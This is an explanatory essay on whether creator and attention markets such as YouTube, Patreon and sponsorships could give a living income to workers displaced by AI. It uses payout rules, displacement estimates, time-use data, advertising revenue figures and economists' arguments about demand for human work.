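# Can Attention Markets Employ the Workers AI Displaces?

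## The question, and what absorbing displaced workers would mean

In an attention market, people earn money from an audience's time through advertising, subscriptions, sales, tips or sponsorship. YouTube and Twitch are attention markets, and so are book publishing and recorded music. A creator makes content, such as a cooking video, a novel or a chess stream, and earns according to the audience the content draws.

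Some people expect attention markets to become a major employer as AI takes over office work. They think people who lose their jobs to AI, or who never get the job they trained for, will make a living from videos, music, writing and streams. The economic argument is that if machines make most goods and services cheaper, households will have money left over, and they may spend it on things they value partly because a human provided them. The economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and creators seem to belong in it. Entry is also easy. An accountant can start a YouTube channel with a phone, but would need years of training and a license to become a nurse.

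Whether attention markets can employ displaced workers depends on what the typical creator earns and what the next entrant would earn. Famous creators' incomes and the industry's total revenue are poor guides to either.

### How creators earn

Advertising is the best-known source of income. A platform sells ads that run before or during a video and passes part of the revenue to the video's creator. On ordinary long videos, YouTube pays creators 55% of net ad revenue. A creator who wants $50,000 a year from these ads alone needs videos that bring in about $91,000 in net ad revenue. YouTube's agreement with creators does not guarantee that they will earn anything.

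Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, follow a different rule, because their ads run in a feed and belong to no single video. YouTube sets aside a pool of money for creators, allocates it according to each creator's share of views, and pays out 45% of each allocation. Suppose the pool is $1 million and one creator's videos draw 1% of the views. That creator's allocation is $10,000, and the payment is $4,500. If other people then upload enough popular videos to double the total number of views, and the pool stays the same size, the creator gets $2,250 for exactly as many viewers as before. (The 45% figure comes from the terms YouTube had in place in April 2026. New earnings rules for Shorts take effect in 2027, according to Southern (2026), in *YouTube Updates Partner Program Terms & Shorts Payout Rules*.)

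Subscriptions and tips come straight from the audience. YouTube pays creators 70% of net revenue from channel memberships and from tipping features such as Super Chat, which lets a viewer pay to make a message stand out during a live stream. Patreon, a site where fans pay creators a monthly membership, charges a 10% platform fee to anyone who published a page after August 4, 2025. Patreon's *Creator fees overview* lists an additional payment processing charge, usually 2.9% plus 30 cents for payments in US dollars. After both fees, the creator keeps about $4.05 of a $5 membership, or 81%, and more than 86% of a $50 payment, because the 30 cents is a smaller share of it. The creator can keep much less when a fan signs up inside Patreon's iPhone app, where Apple takes 30% of eligible purchases and Patreon still takes its 10%, leaving $3 out of $5.

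Creators also sell things, such as merchandise, courses and digital downloads. Patreon charges the same fees on these one-time sales as on memberships.

In sponsorship, a company pays a creator to promote its product, and the platform usually takes no share. The price depends on who is watching as well as how many, so a small channel about woodworking tools can be worth a lot to a company that makes them. But very many people are willing to promote products. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Labor Market for Influencers* (2026), Amanda Geiger explains that anyone with a phone and an internet connection can enter, so the supply curve shifts to the right, and companies buy more hours of influencers' work at a lower price per hour. She also points out that creators who accept too many sponsorships risk losing the audience that made them worth sponsoring.

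Newcomers have to meet audience requirements before some of these payments start. To share in ad revenue, a YouTube channel currently needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views. From February 1, 2027, the viewing requirement doubles to 8,000 hours or 20 million Shorts views, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube Is Making It Harder for New Creators to Get Paid* (2026). The increase applies to new partners, according to Bonk's *YouTube is making it harder for creators to start getting a cut* (2026), and a displaced worker would be one of them. If the average viewer watches for five minutes, 8,000 hours means 96,000 views. YouTube also has a lower tier for channels with 500 subscribers and 3,000 watch hours, but each way of earning has its own requirements.

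### Three tests of absorption

For an attention market to absorb displaced workers, it has to give a large number of them an income they can live on. A side income or a paid hobby does not count. Three questions test this:

- How many people could the market pay a living income?
- What does the median creator earn? (The median is the income of the person in the middle, with half of creators above and half below.)
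- What can the marginal entrant, meaning the next person to join, expect to earn?

People who are optimistic about creators often cite a different number, the mean, which is total income divided by the number of creators. The mean can look healthy in a market where almost nobody makes a living. Take a market with five creators, and treat $50,000 a year as a living income:

| Creator | Income | Income if total revenue doubles |
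|---|---|---|
| A | $295,000 | $590,000 |
| B | $3,500 | $7,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| D | $400 | $800 |
| E | $100 | $200 |
| Mean | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Median | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The mean is $60,000, comfortably above a living income, but four of the five creators earn less than a tenth of a living income. The same $300,000 would support all five if it were split equally, but it now supports only one. Doubling the revenue while keeping each creator's share the same would raise the mean to $120,000 and the median to $2,000, but still only one creator would make a living.

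If a sixth person joins and earns $50 while the total stays at $300,000, the mean falls to $50,000. That still looks like a decent wage, but it is a thousand times what the newcomer earned. The newcomer might instead have been lucky and become the next A. If each entrant drew an income at random from the first column of the table, the average draw would be $60,000, but four draws in five would be $3,500 or less. The likely outcome matters more to a displaced worker than the average one, because the worker has to pay rent from the income they actually get.

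The median can also mislead, because many creators post for fun or pocket money and never meant to live on it. Including them understates what someone working full time could earn. If D and E in the table post only on weekends, it would be unfair to count them as failures. It would be fairer to compare people who put in a working week, but surveys of creators differ a good deal in whom they include.

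A market can do well on one of the three tests and badly on another. A symphony orchestra with one vacancy a year may pay its members well, so median earnings are fine, but the marginal entrant's prospects are terrible. If a market supports a million people while ten million try, the headcount is impressive but median earnings are close to zero. Attention markets can absorb displaced workers only if they do well on all three.

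### How many people would need an income

Both the number of displaced workers and AI's part in displacing them are disputed. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. The researchers who made the estimate warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap.

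Payroll data are some evidence that AI is a cause, at least for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no sign of economy-wide job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and accounted for rising interest rates. It shrank when they controlled for education, and some of it began before generative AI, so they describe their findings as early indicators and make no causal claim.

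Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the same age group using a government household survey. They found no significant rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the unemployment rate almost two percentage points higher, but these comparisons still showed no significant rise. Both studies may be right, because a graduate who fails to get a job as a junior analyst and takes one in a shop is missing from the analysts' payroll but is not unemployed.

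Forecasts of future displacement are larger and less certain. Goldman Sachs economists noted that the layoff wave many people feared for 2026 did not arrive, but they expect AI to displace more workers after 2027. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that one of them, Joseph Briggs, expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition, and also quotes skeptics who doubt that AI will eliminate white-collar work on anything like that scale. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey Global Institute report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that roughly 11 million US workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupations over the next decade. Ramírez and colleagues think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, many of them in healthcare, construction and management. But roughly 85% of the growing jobs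 require a credential or certification, and only about one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining. Much of the appeal of attention markets is that they require no credential.

Paying 1.5 million people $50,000 each would cost about $75 billion a year, on top of what existing creators already earn. If all of it came from ads and creators received YouTube's 55% share, annual ad revenue would have to rise by about $136 billion. Absorbing only a tenth of McKinsey's 11 million would take $55 billion for creators and $100 billion in extra ad revenue. Both estimates assume that the newcomers split the money equally. If the split were as lopsided as in the five-person market, the same money would support far fewer people.

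The displaced workers would also enter the market together. This matters for the third test because today's earnings reflect today's number of creators, and each wave of entrants shifts Geiger's supply curve further. Geiger cites a Morning Consult finding that 57% of Gen Z Americans want to become influencers, and that generation includes the 22-to-25-year-olds whom employers in AI-exposed occupations are hiring less.

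### The argument against absorption

The case against the idea has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention is limited. People have only so many hours a day to watch, listen, read and play, and this attention budget does not grow when the number of creators does.
2. The money that attention brings is limited. Audiences, advertisers and sponsors spend some total amount on content in a year, the revenue pool, and creators as a group cannot earn more than that, less the platforms' cut.
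3. Earnings concentrate. A small share of creators takes most of the money.
4. AI adds content faster than demand for content grows, so the same money is spread over more sellers.
5. Therefore the typical entrant cannot live on what an attention market pays.

None of the premises is enough alone. A limited pool could support millions of people if it were large and evenly shared, and a very unequal market could pay its median member a living wage if there were enough money in it. The argument therefore depends on how many hours and dollars there are, how unequal the market is, how quickly AI content arrives and how much of the audience it takes. Even if the fourth premise, which is the newest, turns out to be wrong, the first three might keep the typical entrant's income below a living wage. The following sections present the case for human creators and then test each premise in turn.

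Someone who believes in absorption could object in three ways. They can accept that hours are limited but argue that an hour of attention will become worth more as people get richer, which would raise the revenue pool without anyone watching more. They can argue that AI content competes mainly with other AI content, because audiences want to know that a person made what they watch. Or they can accept that earnings concentrate under today's payment rules and propose different ones. The third reply is the hardest to carry out, since a larger pool or a loyal audience does little for the median creator if nearly all the new money goes to the people at the top.

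## The case that people will pay for human creators

Creators could earn more in the future than they do now if audiences spend more on content as they get richer, and if audiences care whether a person made it. Alex Imas gives reasons to expect both, although his subject is work in general and he has little to say about creators. He is a professor at the University of Chicago and the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.)

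Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, a 2026 essay, asks what would happen to jobs if machines could make almost everything that people now make. He calls this "a big if" and reasons from there:

1. Automation makes ordinary goods and services cheap.
2. Households can buy more with the same money, so their real incomes rise.
3. As people get richer, they want different things as well as more things.
4. Much of what they want is valuable partly because a human provided it.
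5. Spending moves to this relational sector, and jobs follow the spending.

Expecting displaced workers to become creators also requires assuming that enough of the new spending will go to creators and that it will reach the typical one. Imas does not make this assumption.

The rise in real incomes is also uncertain, because lower prices are little help to someone who has lost a salary. Imas describes how demand could collapse if the owners of capital already have all they want and displaced workers cannot afford to buy anything. He thinks this is unlikely, because people compare themselves with others and do not quickly tire of status. But he believes the speed of change matters a great deal (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*).

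### Richer people want different things

The share of American workers who farm fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today, although farm output has grown enormously. Machines made food cheap, and people could eat only so much, so their spending moved to manufactured goods and later to services. Workers moved to those industries too. Economists call this shift structural change, and it has two main causes.

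One cause is the price effect. If the time needed to build a car halves but a haircut takes as long as before, haircuts become more expensive relative to cars. People who still want haircuts then spend a larger share of their money on them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The other cause is the income effect, in which people with more money choose a different mix of goods even if relative prices stay the same.

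Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated the size of each effect in a 2021 paper. According to Imas, they found that income effects account for over 75% of structural change and price effects for about a quarter. This supports his argument because the price effect depends on human services staying hard to automate. The income effect could send money to human workers even if machines could do the same job, as long as richer people prefer the human.

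Income elasticity measures the income effect for a good as the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by 1%. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends 10%, or $5,000, on relational goods with an income elasticity of 1.5. If its income doubles, it will spend about $14,100 on them, or 14% of its income. If the elasticity were 1, the share would stay at 10%, and if it were below 1, the share would fall, as it did for food.

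Rich households already spend in roughly the way Imas predicts. In the US government's 2022 Consumer Expenditure Survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. The gap was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

This is good evidence that people change what they buy as they get richer, but weaker evidence that they want things because a human provided them. Comin and his colleagues sought to explain the rise of services as a whole, a category that includes video game subscriptions as well as visits from a nurse.

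### Whether buyers pay more for human work

Imas expects people to want human work mainly because they value things that others want and cannot have. Imas and Kristóf Madarász tested this in experiments published in 2023. Buyers were willing to pay roughly twice as much for an identical product when they learned that a randomly chosen group of people could not get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not show off, and the exclusion was random, so they could not infer anything about the product's quality from it.

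He then worked with Graelin Mandel, a doctoral student at Chicago Booth, to test whether AI weakens this effect. People bid real money for physical art prints, and the researchers varied how much AI was involved and how many copies existed. A human-made print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy, and an AI-made print gained 21%. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the comparison was between one copy and 500, and that different people bid under each condition. He also told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI prints, which does not match the 21% in his essay. The essay gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how precise either result is.

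The 44% is the gap between a unique human-made print and one of many copies, not the extra amount people pay for human work. If human and AI prints were worth the same when there were 500 of each, a unique human print would be worth about 19% more than a unique AI print (1.44 divided by 1.21).

Creators rarely sell anything unique. Imas told Patel that the price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. A cooking video is much more like that print, since everyone who watches it gets the same video. A painter who sells originals or a comedian who records a birthday message for one fan can charge for exclusivity, but someone who lives on ad revenue needs as many people as possible to see the same thing.

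Audiences might prefer human work even when it isn't exclusive. Many studies have found that people rate creative work lower if they believe a machine made it, according to *Beauty Is Human* (2026). Researchers have found this for paintings, music and news headlines. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, a connection with its maker, and the experience they attribute to a human mind.

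*Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, a 2023 paper, reports six experiments with 2,965 people, who valued the same art less when it had an AI label, even when AI had only helped a human artist. In one exercise, participants valued the AI-labelled art 62% less, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. The researchers chose 14 minor works by well-known artists, including Gauguin and Warhol, and 14 AI imitations of their styles. Participants generally could not tell them apart, even when they were sure they could.

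But creators live on their audience's time and money, which a good rating doesn't by itself provide. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-written, and asked how much money they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish it. People rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they were willing to pay and work just as much to read the rest. They also spent as long reading it, so a website selling ads beside the story would have earned the same with either label.

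Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no premium for human work. They recruited 1,025 Americans online for three studies and set up a market for simple computer games. Human designers improved a basic game by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. For the other games, a second AI wrote the instructions. Buyers tried the games and bid real money to play them for at least a minute. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. In a later study, buyers also offered less for games by creative professionals, about a third of whom were content creators, than for the AI's games.

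The researchers told some buyers who had designed each game and told others nothing. Buyers who did not know offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones, and buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference. The uninformed buyers had not worked out which games were human, since on average they gave the AI's games a 59% chance of having a human designer and the human games 58%.

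This does not rule out a human premium for creators. The human designers had used AI to write the code, and buyers may have marked their games down for that. The designers were also strangers whose work the buyers played for about a minute, whereas a fan may have watched the same streamer every week for years. But a displaced worker who starts a channel is also a stranger to viewers, and the experiment suggests that being human will not be enough to persuade people to pay for a newcomer's work.

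### Serving a few people or thousands

Even if people pay extra for human work, the number of jobs this creates depends on how many customers each worker can serve. Suppose 100,000 families want a human tutor for an hour a week. If each tutor teaches 25 hours a week, the families need 4,000 tutors. If the same families instead want to watch a human explain algebra on video, one teacher is enough, and that teacher may have recorded the videos already.

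Imas estimates that relational work already employs nearly 50 million people in the US, in education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services. Most of them serve one or a few customers at a time. A nurse can look after only so many patients in a shift, so hospitals have to hire more nurses when demand grows. The 50 million figure therefore gives little idea of how many creators the economy could support.

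Imas told Lichtenberg that performers and art are "kind of red herrings" and that he has in mind people such as Starbucks workers, whom customers value just for their human company. He told Patel that the performer is "the wrong reference class" and gave the example of a doctor. Software could take over the insurance forms and the calls to pharmaceutical companies, leaving the doctor to deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. If patients would pay more for a human to do that, the job is relational. Imas also said that nobody has the data to sort relational jobs from others. Collecting it would mean asking people how much more they would pay to keep a human in each part of a service.

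He still sees some place for creators. He lists live performers among the jobs that will last, and he points out that billionaires, who can buy any entertainment they like, spend a lot of their time on podcasts and social media. But they spend much of that time talking, which shows how much people want an audience and adds to the content competing for attention.

One way to tell the two kinds of work apart is to ask whether twice as many customers would need twice as many workers. Some cases are difficult:

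- **A teacher with a small online class.** Suppose she teaches six children at a time and charges each family $15 an hour, which brings in $90. A seventh child has to wait for another class, and once her week is full, the next child needs another teacher. This is relational work that happens to take place on the internet. If she records her lessons and sells the recordings, she can serve any number of children, but so can everyone else who has recorded the same lessons.
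- **A streamer who talks to 30 regulars.** He knows their names and asks about their jobs, which he could not do with 3,000 people. But anyone can watch, so he has no seats to sell and depends on tips and memberships. At YouTube's 70% share, he would need about $200 a month from each regular to make $50,000 a year. Some people pay a personal trainer that much, but the trainer gives them an hour to themselves. The streamer's work is relational, but he earns his living in an attention market.
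- **A live musician.** A wedding band can play only one wedding at a time, so if more couples want live music on a Saturday in June, more bands get work. A stadium act can sell tens of thousands of tickets for one night, and a recording has no limit. The same guitarist might do relational work on Saturday and attention work on Monday, when she uploads a song.

An accountant who loses her job would probably be safer in work where each customer takes up some of her time, because demand for that work creates openings for other people. But many of the jobs Imas has in mind, such as nursing, teaching and therapy, require training and licenses, and YouTube looks attractive because it requires neither.

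### New things to buy

Philip Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch, doubts that spending will keep moving toward human work. His argument, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), is that people will keep inventing other things to buy. (Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

He asks the reader to imagine an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, when hardly anyone there sings for a living. The economist might reason that people will get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until nobody wants any more of them, while a song will always need a singer. The economist would then expect people to eventually spend nearly all their money on songs. A thousand years later, the share they spend on songs is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.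 In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell writes that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost none of their income on human performers.

He also describes the problem mathematically. Suppose people's satisfaction, u, is roughly

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human work, and N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods could ever provide. Each extra machine-made good adds e^(−K/N), which shrinks toward zero as K grows. Prices follow the value of one more unit, so spending on machine-made goods is proportional to K·e^(−K/N), and spending on human work is proportional to L·e^(−L). The number of people is limited, so L can stay at 1:

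| Machine-made goods (K) | Most satisfaction they could provide (N) | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

In the second row, machines make ten times as much of the same goods. People have enough of them, so they spend nearly all their money on human work. This is the strongest form of Imas's case, and Trammell presents it as a real possibility. In the third row, output grows just as much, but new inventions have also raised N, so people still want more machine-made goods and spend 1% of their money on human work. Which row the future resembles depends on how quickly people and AI invent new things worth buying.

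Trammell thinks the third is more likely. He offers the analogy of Coca-Cola, whose original drink had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today because other companies kept inventing new sodas. But he grants that human identity might turn out to be special. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, although the computers play better.

Imas replies that performers are a poor guide to the relational sector because they are such a small part of it. He also thinks today's rich are more informative than medieval lords, because they can buy almost any machine-made substitute and still spend more on human services, whereas a lord who hired musicians had no recordings to choose instead. Trammell answers that the rich may do this only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made things they would like better. But he accepts that the sector may have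 grown a lot over time if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational.

Imas's reply is a good argument about nurses and baristas but a much weaker one about creators, who are performers or close to it. He disputes what the small amount spent on performers implies about the rest of the relational sector, but not that the amount is small.

If people always spent 0.5% of their income on creators, an economy twice as large could pay twice as many creators $50,000 a year. But other people's incomes would have risen too, and if creators expected to earn as much as everyone else, that 0.5% would support only about 0.5% of earners, however rich the country became. To employ a larger share of workers at typical pay, creators would need a larger share of spending, and performers have not gained one in a thousand years of economic growth.

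Trammell also notes that Imas's theory could hold without leaving displaced workers better off. Human labor might keep a sizable share of the world's income only because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's wages shrink as a share of the economy. He expects human entertainment to get harder to sell as machine-made entertainment improves, since the two compete for people's time.

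## How much attention there is, and how much money it brings

Audiences have limited hours, and those hours bring creators limited money from advertisers, sponsors and fans. Dividing that money by the number of creators gives their average income. The typical creator earns less than the average, so if the average is too low to live on, the typical income is too.

### Attention as a budget

In a 1971 essay on the design of organizations, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon was thinking of managers and officials with too much to read, but his reasoning also applies to entertainment. If the number of videos doubles while total viewing time stays the same, the average video gets half as much viewing time.

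In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), the economist Gary Becker counted the time an activity takes as part of its cost, valued at what the person could earn by working instead. By that measure, a $15 film that takes three hours costs $105 to someone who earns $30 an hour. Most YouTube videos are free, so the viewer's time makes up almost all of their cost. As people get richer, they can spend more on entertainment, but they also have more reason to be choosy, because they have no more hours than before.

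Trammell's expectation that human entertainment will get harder to sell as machines improve rests on Becker's point. In the formula behind the strongest version of Imas's case, machine-made goods and human work add to people's satisfaction separately, so having plenty of one takes nothing away from the other. In his Forethought essay, Trammell also gives a version in which they compete for the same hours:

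u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

K is still the quantity of machine-made goods, but L is now the fraction of time people spend on human work, and N is the quality of the machine-made goods. Spending all your time on human work is worth 1, and spending it all on machine-made entertainment is worth Q = N(1 − e^(−K)). Moving an hour from machines to humans is worthwhile only if Q is less than 1. Suppose N is 2. When K is 0.5, Q is 0.79, and people spend all their time on human work. When K reaches 1, Q rises to 1.26, and they spend no time on human work.

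At that point people would turn down human work even if it were free. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most movies, including many he would mildly enjoy, because of the time they take. He also expects rich people who prefer driverless taxis to refuse a free ride with a human driver.

The switch from all to nothing happens because the formula treats every hour of human work as equally enjoyable. In practice, the first hour with a favorite streamer is probably better than the tenth. We can allow for this by replacing the final L with its square root, so that each extra hour adds less. People then spend a fraction 1/(4Q²) of their time on human work, as long as Q is at least 0.5. Human creators always keep some of their audience, but their share of people's time is only 25% when Q is 1, about 6% when Q is 2, and 1% when Q is 5.

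Better technology can also improve human work. Trammell grants that modern sound equipment makes concerts more fun, but he expects advanced machines to improve robot-made experiences by at least as much. His argument is about a future in which machine-made entertainment is better in every way except that no human made it, so it does not show that AI videos are already worth more of a viewer's time than human ones.

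### How many hours people have

Americans aged 15 and over had about 5.2 hours of leisure a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). Interviewers phoned about 6,100 people and asked them to recount the previous day, activity by activity.

| Hours per day, 2025 | Everyone | Employed | Not employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | 2.61 | 1.98 | 3.57 |
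| Games and leisure computer use | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Reading | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| **These three together** | **3.50** | **2.69** | **4.73** |
| Socializing | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Sports, relaxing and other leisure | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.28 |
| All leisure | 5.16 | 4.17 | 6.66 |

The first three rows, which match the attention budget most closely, add up to 3.5 hours a day, or about 1,278 hours a year. Social media and most video games count as computer use, although the Bureau puts board games in the same category. Video alone has taken more than half of all leisure time for four years in a row, according to an analysis of the same survey by VAB, a trade body for video advertising, reported in PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* (2026).

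Creators can gain time that people now spend on other activities. Between 2015 and 2025, games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day, while socializing fell from 41 to 35 minutes. The 12 extra minutes come to 73 hours a year, or about 6% of today's media hours. Total leisure rose only slightly from its 2024 level of 5.07 hours a day, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025). An aging population may add some hours, since people aged 65 to 74 have 6.9 hours of leisure a day, compared with 3.9 for people aged 35 to 44. But even if Americans spent all their leisure time on media, their media hours would grow by less than half.

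### Two screens, and more time at home

The survey also misses most media use that happens alongside another activity. It records only the main activity when someone reports two at once, so a podcast during the drive to work counts as travel, and scrolling on a phone in front of the television may not count at all. Commercial trackers that add up each medium separately have put the American total above ten hours a day.

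Creators can earn money from people who are half-listening, but the extra hours are a poor guide to extra income. Suppose a company spends $10 a year on ads to reach someone who watches TV for two hours a day. If that person starts scrolling on a phone while watching, a tracker will count four hours of media a day, but the person will have no more money to spend on the company's products. The company will probably split its $10 between the two screens, halving the ad revenue per counted hour.

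People without jobs spend about two hours a day more than employed people on TV, games, computers and reading. This difference overstates how much time a laid-off accountant would add, because the group without jobs includes retirees, who watch a lot of television, and students.

*Time Use During the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) gives a better idea of what happens when work disappears. It uses the same survey for 2003 to 2010 and finds that leisure absorbed roughly half of the lost working hours, most of it sleep and television. Housework and similar unpaid work absorbed about 30%, and job search between 2% and 6%. At that rate, someone who lost a 40-hour-a-week job would gain almost three hours of leisure a day, including extra sleep.

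Even the larger figure of two hours would add little to the nation's total attention. If 5% of people lost their jobs and each spent two more hours a day watching, playing and reading, the national average would rise by six minutes, or about 3%.

### From hours to income

One equation connects the attention budget to what creators earn:

y = h × p × s / f

- y is the mean income of a creator.
- h is the number of hours a year that the average person spends on media.
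- p is the revenue that each of those hours brings in.
- s is the share of the revenue that reaches human creators.
- f is the share of the population who are creators.

Creators' total income is the population times h × p × s, and the number of creators is the population times f. Dividing total income by the number of creators cancels out the population, so the average income per creator is (h × p × s) / f.

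Suppose people spend 1,560 hours a year on media, or 30 hours a week, each hour brings in 30 cents, and half the money reaches human creators. Creators then earn $234 a year from each person's attention. If 1% of people are creators, there are 100 people for each creator, and creators earn $23,400 on average. If 5% are creators, there are 20 people for each creator, and the average is $4,680. To earn $50,000, a creator would need all the media time of about 214 people.

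The equation is true by definition, so the argument is about whether h, p or s rises when more people become creators. A new creator who persuades viewers to sleep less raises h, and one who draws them away from a network drama raises s. A new creator whose viewers would otherwise have watched another creator raises neither, so the two split the income that one earned before.

The equation also leaves out international trade in videos. An American creator can earn money from viewers in Germany, but American viewers also watch creators in Britain and India.

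### How big the revenue pool is

WPP Media, which plans and buys advertising for large companies, forecasts that worldwide advertising revenue will reach about $1.3 trillion in 2026, 11% more than in 2025 (Business Quarter, *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%*, 2026).

Advertising has been growing faster than the economy. Worldwide ad revenue rose from $639 billion in 2019 to $1,033 billion in 2024, according to WPP Media's *2025 Global Midyear Forecast* (2025). World GDP rose from roughly $88 trillion to $111 trillion over the same period, so advertising's share of it grew from about 0.7% to 0.9%. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts the share at a little over 1% in 2026, the highest since 1999. US ad revenue was about $405 billion in 2025, according to World Screen's *WPP Updates Ad Forecast* (2025), or about 1.3% of US GDP.

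Americans had almost exactly as much leisure in 2025 as in 2024, yet WPP expected US ad revenue to grow by 5.6%, which supports the idea that an hour of attention can become more valuable. But much of the new money goes to companies that don't need creators. WPP Media forecasts $279.5 billion for search advertising in 2026 and about $196 billion for retail media, mostly ads on the websites of shops such as Amazon. WPP classes only $720 billion, about 55% of the total, as content-driven, meaning the ads appear with television, social media, podcasts and other things people watch, hear or read.

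Estimates of creators' revenue vary widely. WPP Media (2025) expected creators to bring in $184.9 billion worldwide in 2025. According to VideoWeek (2025), that includes brand deals, sponsorships and ad revenue from platforms. It equals about 17% of the $1.08 trillion that WPP then expected for all advertising, although that total may exclude some brand deals. Cedar News' *Creator economy to hit $116 billion as brands hike spending* (2026) cites a consulting firm's figure of $116 billion for 2026.

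If each creator received $50,000, WPP's figure would support 3.7 million people worldwide, and the lower figure 2.3 million. Someone in Manila or Lagos can live on much less than $50,000, so the money could support many more people there. But a displaced American would then have to compete for the same sponsors with people who can afford to charge less.

Platforms pay creators less than half of this money. Brand deals and sponsorships make up 60% of WPP's figure, according to Tubefilter (2025), and about 70% of creators' income, according to *Explaining creator economy* (Rijo, 2026). If the other 40% of WPP's figure comes from platforms, it amounts to $74 billion. Tubefilter also reports that platforms built around creators were expected to earn more than $325 billion from ads in 2025, so about 23 cents of each ad dollar would reach creators, much less than the 55% YouTube pays on long videos.

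YouTube announced in September 2025 that it had paid creators, artists and media companies more than $100 billion over four years. That is more than $25 billion a year, enough to pay half a million people $50,000 each, but much of it goes to record labels and television companies.

The US figures come from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising. American advertisers spent $13.9 billion on creators in 2021 and $29.5 billion in 2024, according to Marketing Dive (2025). Spending reached $37 billion in 2025, and the IAB expects $44 billion in 2026, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Creator spend hits $37B*. If all $37 billion had gone to creators, it would have paid 740,000 people $50,000 each. That is about half the 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing from the American economy, and the 740,000 people would have to include everyone who is already a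 creator.

Trammell also judges the size of the pool by looking at arts, entertainment and recreation. The sector makes up 1.1% of US GDP, slightly less than mining, and its wages come to less than 0.6%. Official statistics include sports teams, casinos, gyms, museums and independent artists in the sector, but not film studios, broadcasters or record companies. This makes it an imperfect guide to creators, but it shows how small the market for human performance is in a rich country. Paying $50,000 each to the 11 million workers who may need new occupations would cost $550 billion a year, or about 1.8% of GDP, which is three times the sector's current wages.

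Only about half of what the sector produces becomes wages, and the rest covers other costs and the owners' profits. A creator who works independently keeps the profits but has to pay for cameras, software and perhaps an editor.

These estimates could be too low. In *The creator economy may be bigger than we think* (Ma, 2026), the UBS economist Paul Donovan points out that official labor surveys do not list "social media influencer" as an occupation, and he thinks statisticians tend to undercount small online sellers. He also thinks most creators probably earn extra income rather than a living.

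### The average income with real figures

Roughly 280 million Americans are 15 or older, and at 1,278 hours each, they spend about 358 billion hours a year on media. If 55% of US ad revenue is content-driven, as it is worldwide, those hours brought in about $223 billion in 2025, or 62 cents an hour. The $37 billion that advertisers spent on creators is about 17% of that $223 billion.

| | Hours a year (h) | Revenue per hour (p) | Share for creators (s) | Money per person | Mean income if 1% are creators | Mean income if 5% are creators |
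|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 1,560 | $0.30 | 50% | $234 | $23,400 | $4,680 |
| US advertising in 2025 | 1,278 | $0.62 | 17% | $132 | $13,200 | $2,640 |
| Fans pay as much again | 1,278 | $0.73 | 29% | $264 | $26,400 | $5,290 |
| Creators get half of all content advertising | 1,278 | $0.62 | 50% | $398 | $39,800 | $7,950 |

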